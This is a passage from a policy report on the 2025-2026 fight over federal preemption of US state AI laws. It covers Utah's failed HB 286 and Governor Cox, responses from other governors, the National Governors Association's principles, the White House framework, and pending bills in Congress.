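Cox was friendlier to Trump's aims. At an AI summit in Utah on 2 December 2025, he said he would much prefer a Congress that could pass a bill, but that otherwise "the states must act" (Cabrera, 2025, *'States must act'*). He thought government should not tell companies how to develop AI, but should step in when they used it to give his child "a sexualized chat bot". He also announced a "pro-human" AI initiative and plans to spend $10 million on training and education.

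In a post on X shortly before the signing, Cox asked Trump for "an alternative AI executive order focused on human flourishing" that would protect children and keep America competitive, according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*. DeSantis, by contrast, had disputed Trump's power to override the states by order.

Two months later the White House intervened in Utah. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence White House memo dated 12 February, declares the administration "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill". HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, report safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A state House committee had backed it unanimously. A source quoted in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI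 transparency bill* (2026) said federal officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting any changes that would satisfy them. The White House probably opposed the bill because it resembled California's SB 53, which could become a national standard without any action by Congress if Republican states copied it.

Cox answered a week after the memo, at a Politico event in Washington. Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reported that he supported Trump's push for American leadership in AI but distinguished developing a model to compete with China from selling sexualized chatbots to children in Utah. He said he would get involved if companies did the latter, and that "the Supreme Court is going to back me up". He also said regulation should be left to the states, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI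 bill* (2026).

HB 286 fell on both sides of the line Cox had drawn. It protected children, but its rules on catastrophic risk applied to the companies that develop the models. Fiefia insisted that the bill would not interfere with development, since companies would only have to explain how they would keep people safe. Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns and mentioned national security. Parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to Cox and legislative leaders, pleading with them to move the bill forward (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

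The bill went no further. Accounts of its failure do not mention Cox pressing legislators to pass it, so in this case he seems to have defended the states' powers only in speeches. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". According to KUER, the bill had been stuck since the beginning of February, before the memo, but the White House also began talking to Fiefia at that time.

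Utah passed other AI laws that session. FOX 13's *2026 Utah legislature on energy and technology* (2026) lists successful bills on deepfake pornography, defamation by deepfake and the use of AI in classrooms, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state had passed none. On 24 March, Cox signed a bill titled "Artificial Intelligence Modifications", according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Gov. Cox signs 47 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (2026). A separate chatbot bill from Fiefia, on the harm that Cox talked about most, passed the House but failed in the Senate.

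### Other governors and the charge of Democratic silence

On 12 December 2025, the day after the signing, David Moore and Donald Shaw of the news site Sludge wrote that Democratic governors had been silent while Republicans fought preemption loudly. Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump's Attack* (2025) repeated the criticism and suggested a possible explanation. Lobbyists for OpenAI, Meta and other companies had just attended the Democratic governors' annual meeting in Phoenix, where they reportedly met Newsom, Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, Andy Beshear of Kentucky and Wes Moore of Maryland.

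The charge was wrong about how several governors responded to the order. Newsom had attacked it the day before, despite the lobbyists. In a statement on 12 December, Phil Murphy of New Jersey said the order "violates states' rights" and promised to work with governors of both parties to limit its effects (Murphy, 2025, *Statement by Governor Murphy on the Trump Administration's Executive Order*). PYMNTS's *States Vow to Plow Ahead With AI Regulations Despite Trump's Executive Order* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for JB Pritzker of Illinois, whom Trump had called "unreasonable" at the signing, describing the order as "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach". It also quotes Tony Evers of Wisconsin, who wrote to Trump that it was "breathtaking" to threaten a state's funding over bipartisan laws against sexual deepfakes and deceptive political ads.

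Four is still a small share of the 23 Democratic governors then in office, and Sludge had a stronger case about the months before, when the most prominent protests by governors came from Republicans. But Sludge compared that earlier Republican activity with the first day of Democrats' reactions to the order. It also counted Sanders among the order's opponents, although she changed her tone in early December and does not seem to have criticized the order at all.

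Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, was the governor closest to Trump's position, having supported the ten-year moratorium proposed in Congress. It is unclear whether he or any other governor publicly welcomed the order itself.

### State lawmaking after the order

Legal experts quoted by Northey and Clark had predicted that the threat of lawsuits and lost funding would discourage states from regulating. Six months later, an Associated Press review, published by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found little sign of this nationally. It quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who said that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, with Republicans among the sponsors. The review also reported no indication that the administration had withheld money or gone to court against a state AI law, but the Justice Department had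 in fact joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April.

The new bills were often narrower than earlier ones, covering matters such as chatbots' conversations with children or employers' use of AI. The Associated Press traced this mostly to governors, who had vetoed or derailed broader bills that they thought too hard on the industry. But Illinois lawmakers, including Republicans, almost unanimously passed a bill that borrowed from the California and New York laws on frontier models and also required developers to hire an independent auditor. It was awaiting Pritzker's signature in June.

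Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic governor of Virginia, signed an order that tightened standards for data centers in the same week as Newsom's September order on AI safety, according to *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026).

The best evidence of deterrence comes from Republican states, and most of it involves calls and memos from the White House rather than the order's formal tools. According to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump on 3 March to ease the pressure on Utah and other states. On 7 April, Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, told colleagues that the White House had called that morning about his AI bill. He then offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House" that deleted parts of the bill and kept its focus on child safety and transparency.

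Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a bill that keeps health providers from relying on automated systems alone to process claims, so these cases do not show that Republican states gave up on AI law. Many bills also fail every year without federal pressure, which makes the number of stalled bills weak evidence of the order's effect.

Missouri is the clearest case in which the order's own threat mattered. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, had proposed making the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. He told The Daily Signal that two Republican colleagues held up the debate because they feared losing almost $90 million in federal broadband money that their rural constituents needed for internet access. Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI protections without losing any federal broadband money. He then called the White House, where he was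 told that the bill was too broad and its penalties "a bit steep", and began work on an eleventh version.

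## The National Governors Association and the federal law it wants

Most governors who objected to Trump's order in December 2025 did so individually. The NGA, which exists partly to speak for all governors, did not join other state and local associations in protesting. Almost a year later, it published principles that accept a large federal role in AI law but ask Congress to be careful about overriding the states.

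### How the NGA is led

The National Governors Association (NGA) is more than a century old. In its 2018 statement to Congress, *Federalism Implications of Treating States as Stakeholders*, the NGA described itself as a forum for governors "to speak with a unified voice" to the federal government. A chair and a vice chair from opposite parties lead it. When Trump signed the order, the chair was Kevin Stitt, the Republican governor of Oklahoma, and the vice chair was Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland. Moore is now chair, and Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, is vice chair.

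It is unclear how many governors must agree before the National Governors Association (NGA) takes a position on behalf of all governors. In practice, small groups handle much of the policy work. Task forces led by governors draw up requests to the federal government, and the AI principles came from a council with four leaders. The NGA's *State/Federal Relations* page does not include AI among its four general priorities, which are emergency management, faster permitting, flexibility and funding for Medicaid and welfare programs, and payment for projects the federal government has already promised to fund.

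### The protests of 2025

On 26 June 2025, six associations of state and local officials asked congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. They were the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO, 2025) and groups representing counties, cities, mayors, local managers and state governments. They opposed tying any federal money to the moratorium, arguing that this would punish rural areas in particular, and also asked Congress to reject future attempts at preemption.

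The NGA did not sign, but neither did the National Conference of State Legislatures, which joined a similar protest six months later, so a missing signature is weak evidence of an association's position. The NGA's leaders were divided. Its chair, Jared Polis of Colorado, supported the moratorium, while Stitt, then vice chair, was among the 17 Republican governors who opposed it the next day in a letter that the Republican Governors Association published as *Republican Governors Praise One Big Beautiful Bill*. It is not known whether this division kept the NGA from signing.

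In November, NASCIO wrote to Congress again, this time about the defense bill. It objected that supporters presented preemption as a way to keep children safe online, when the measure would in effect stop states from protecting them.

NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) followed on 19 December, eight days after Trump signed the order. The National Conference of State Legislatures signed this time, along with the Council of State Governments and the national associations of cities and mayors. The signers complained that the order ignored years of careful state lawmaking, created uncertainty about federal funding and could lead to expensive lawsuits.

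The associations asked Trump to reconsider and to work with them on "a strong, unified framework". They also proposed an Intergovernmental AI Working Group, where state and local officials would help identify state policies that could inform national ones. So they objected to national AI rules being imposed without the states, not to national rules in general. Route Fifty's *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* (2026) reported that people were still calling for the working group a month later. There is no sign that the White House agreed to it.

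The NGA was again not among the signers. It may have commented separately on the defense bill or the order that winter, but no comment is known. Its 25 January 2026 statement on federalism was about public safety, not AI. That month it started a working group on AI and jobs, according to its *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work*. The group was to meet every two months and produce a guide for governors by November.

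The NGA does sometimes respond publicly to the White House. After an executive order on elections, apparently in spring 2026, it issued *NGA Reaffirms Commitment to State Authority Over Elections*. The NGA pointed out that the Constitution "grants states the authority to administer elections" but did not criticize the order or ask Trump to withdraw it.

The NGA was blunter in 2017, when it joined the National Conference of State Legislatures in opposing a bill to limit states' power over out-of-state businesses, in a release titled *NGA, NCSL Oppose Preemption Bill Under Consideration by Congress*. So the NGA has no general rule against opposing preemption, and its reasons for staying out of the AI protests are unknown.

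In 2026 the NGA also rewrote its general policy on federalism for the first time in years. Missoula Current, a Montana news site, reported that the new version would cover AI regulation and governors' control of their National Guards. John Dinan, a political scientist advising the NGA on the rewrite, said both parties had used federalism opportunistically, depending on which held power in Washington. The new policy seems to be the NGA's Principles of Federalism, whose preamble lists health, safety and business regulation among the subjects that belong to the states.

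### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations, not a bill, for the federal law that section 8 of Trump's order had called for.

The National Governors Association's *In Summary* sets out the framework's seven subjects: children, communities and infrastructure, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and preemption. Under the last of these, states would keep:

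- laws of general application that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud
- their control over zoning and where data centers go
- rules for their own purchases and use of AI

States could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers a matter of interstate commerce and national security. They also could not "unduly burden" lawful uses of AI or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

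The order exempted child safety laws, but the framework protects only "generally applicable" ones, meaning laws that apply to everyone. One example is a ban on child sexual abuse material, which the framework says states may also enforce against AI images. A law written only for companion chatbots, like the one DeSantis wanted, might not qualify. The rule about developers could also endanger laws like Minnesota's, which penalizes companies for technology that other people use to make fake nudes.

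In other areas, the framework recommends congressional action but little regulation of AI companies. It calls for parental controls, safeguards against self-harm, and measures to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills. It recommends relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

The NGA took no position on any of this. In its summary, it noted "a preference for a larger federal role" and "some state authority" left in place.

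### The House draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal in Congress on 4 June. They wanted comments on the 269-page discussion draft of their Great American AI Act before introducing it as a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but states could still regulate how people use AI.

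The draft intrudes much less on the states than the 2025 moratorium. It would last three years instead of ten, leave most consumer laws in force, and replace the state rules with federal ones. The biggest AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would face an audit every six months.

Labor unions, consumer groups and House Democrats still opposed the draft, some of them within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The headline is misleading, since the freeze applied to laws on AI development and not to consumer protection in general. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

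In July, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a committee to take it up in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. In mid-September, however, Congress did not expect to vote on AI regulation soon, and the House was instead preparing to vote on keeping data center costs off residents' bills, according to St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.

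Much of this dispute is about whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling. Every company would have to meet a federal floor and states could demand more, whereas a ceiling would prevent states from going further. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked Senate leaders for a floor. They also wanted binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and warned against giving up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". A floor does little for a company that wants one set of rules, because it may still face different additional requirements in each of the 50 states.

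### The governors' council

Moore announced on 1 October that he was forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI. Trump had met AI executives at the White House that week and signed a voluntary accord with them that he called "morally binding". Moore dismissed the meeting as a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had argued for more transparency or regulation (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). He said that without federal leadership, governors "cannot just sit on our hands".

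This was a change for the NGA, whose earlier work on AI had focused on jobs. In July, at an event where Moore and Cox spoke, it had announced a $1 million partnership on state AI policy with RAISE US, a group that helps workers adjust to AI. By October the politics had also changed. Executives were warning that AI could threaten humanity, and governors in five states had issued orders or taken other steps on AI or data centers within a month. One of them was Moore, who was running for reelection and called parts of his 2024 order on AI "antiquated now".

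The group eventually became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. "Dominance" is Trump's word, used in the order and the White House framework, and it probably made the council easier for Republican governors to join. The council's leaders are two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Braun and Cox. They do not include DeSantis or Newsom, the order's best-known critics.

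### The six principles

The council's principles came out on 22 November in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). They are meant to make state laws more alike and to inform the incoming Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Humans must stay in control'*, summarizes them:

- The federal government should deal with national and international risks from developing AI, while states protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it.
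- Policy should advance innovation and protect the public.
- Workers whose jobs AI disrupts should get help.
- Safeguards should match credible risks, based on evidence, and governments should review them as the technology changes.
- Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other.
- Rules should not favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market.

Most of these are hard to disagree with, and the White House could agree to several of them. The first matters most, along with two more specific requests that Stanciuc attributes to Bloomberg. The governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models and a requirement that developers report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

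| | White House framework, March 2026 | NGA principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | States should not regulate it | The federal government handles national and international risks |
| Using AI | States may not unduly burden lawful uses | States keep the flexibility to govern use |
| Preemption | Congress should override burdensome state AI laws | Congress should be careful, and work with states on national standards |
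| Advanced models | Industry-led standards, no new rulemaking body; security agencies able to evaluate models | Independent safety reviews and incident reports |
| Workers | Training and research, without new regulation | Help for workers facing disruption |
| Small companies | Support for adopting AI | No rules that favor large companies |

The two plans divide responsibility similarly, leaving development mainly to the federal government. Cox had divided it in nearly the same way in February. Under that division, California's SB 53 would be largely a federal matter, because it governs how developers plan for catastrophes. The governors have therefore conceded a good deal. It is unclear whether they would accept losing such laws before Congress has replaced them.

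The line between development and use is also hard to apply. A state that bars chatbots from encouraging children to hurt themselves is regulating use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. Under the White House framework, the company could then argue that the state was regulating development. The governors would presumably side with the state, but their principles don't seem to include a test for settling the dispute.

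The governors disagree more clearly with the White House about what the federal government should do with its share of AI oversight. Trump's accord with the companies includes internal and external reviews, but it is voluntary, and the governors want mandatory reporting. On this point they are closer to the House draft, which combines federal audits with state control over how AI is used. They have not said whether they would accept the draft's three-year preemption.

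The NGA has kept room to oppose federal preemption. According to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), the governors warn in the principles that they will judge any preemption against the Principles of Federalism, which does not commit them to rejecting it.

The main criticism also comes from Charles's article, published on the conservative site Townhall, which faults the governors for demanding a say in regulating something they admit they do not understand. It reproduces a post on X by Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who wrote that the four had acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because it applies equally to Congress and because governments can learn more from outside reviews and incident reports. Mohibi's better point is that the principles might be a useful start, but their value depends on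 turning broad ideas into rules that keep up with the technology.

It is also uncertain how many governors support the principles. Moore said governors "from across the country" agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, but that is much easier to agree on than a division of powers.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have passed any law preempting state AI laws by early December. In late November, according to Charles, Obernolte was hopeful that a bipartisan AI bill could pass before the end of the year, since major parts of it had already been through committee and were waiting for the House to act. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

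The new defense bill is the obvious way to pass preemption quickly, as it was in 2025. By October the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). There is no clear sign that anyone has tried to add preemption to the bill. The AI dispute over it in November was about export controls on chips, which Tiahrt wanted Congress to leave out (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

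Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. That makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely, given how Democrats received even the June draft. Narrower preemption is still possible, since Trahan, a Democrat, helped write that draft. Trump can still veto a bill and has been asking for a single national standard since November 2025, so Democrats who want binding federal safety rules may have to give up some state laws to get them.
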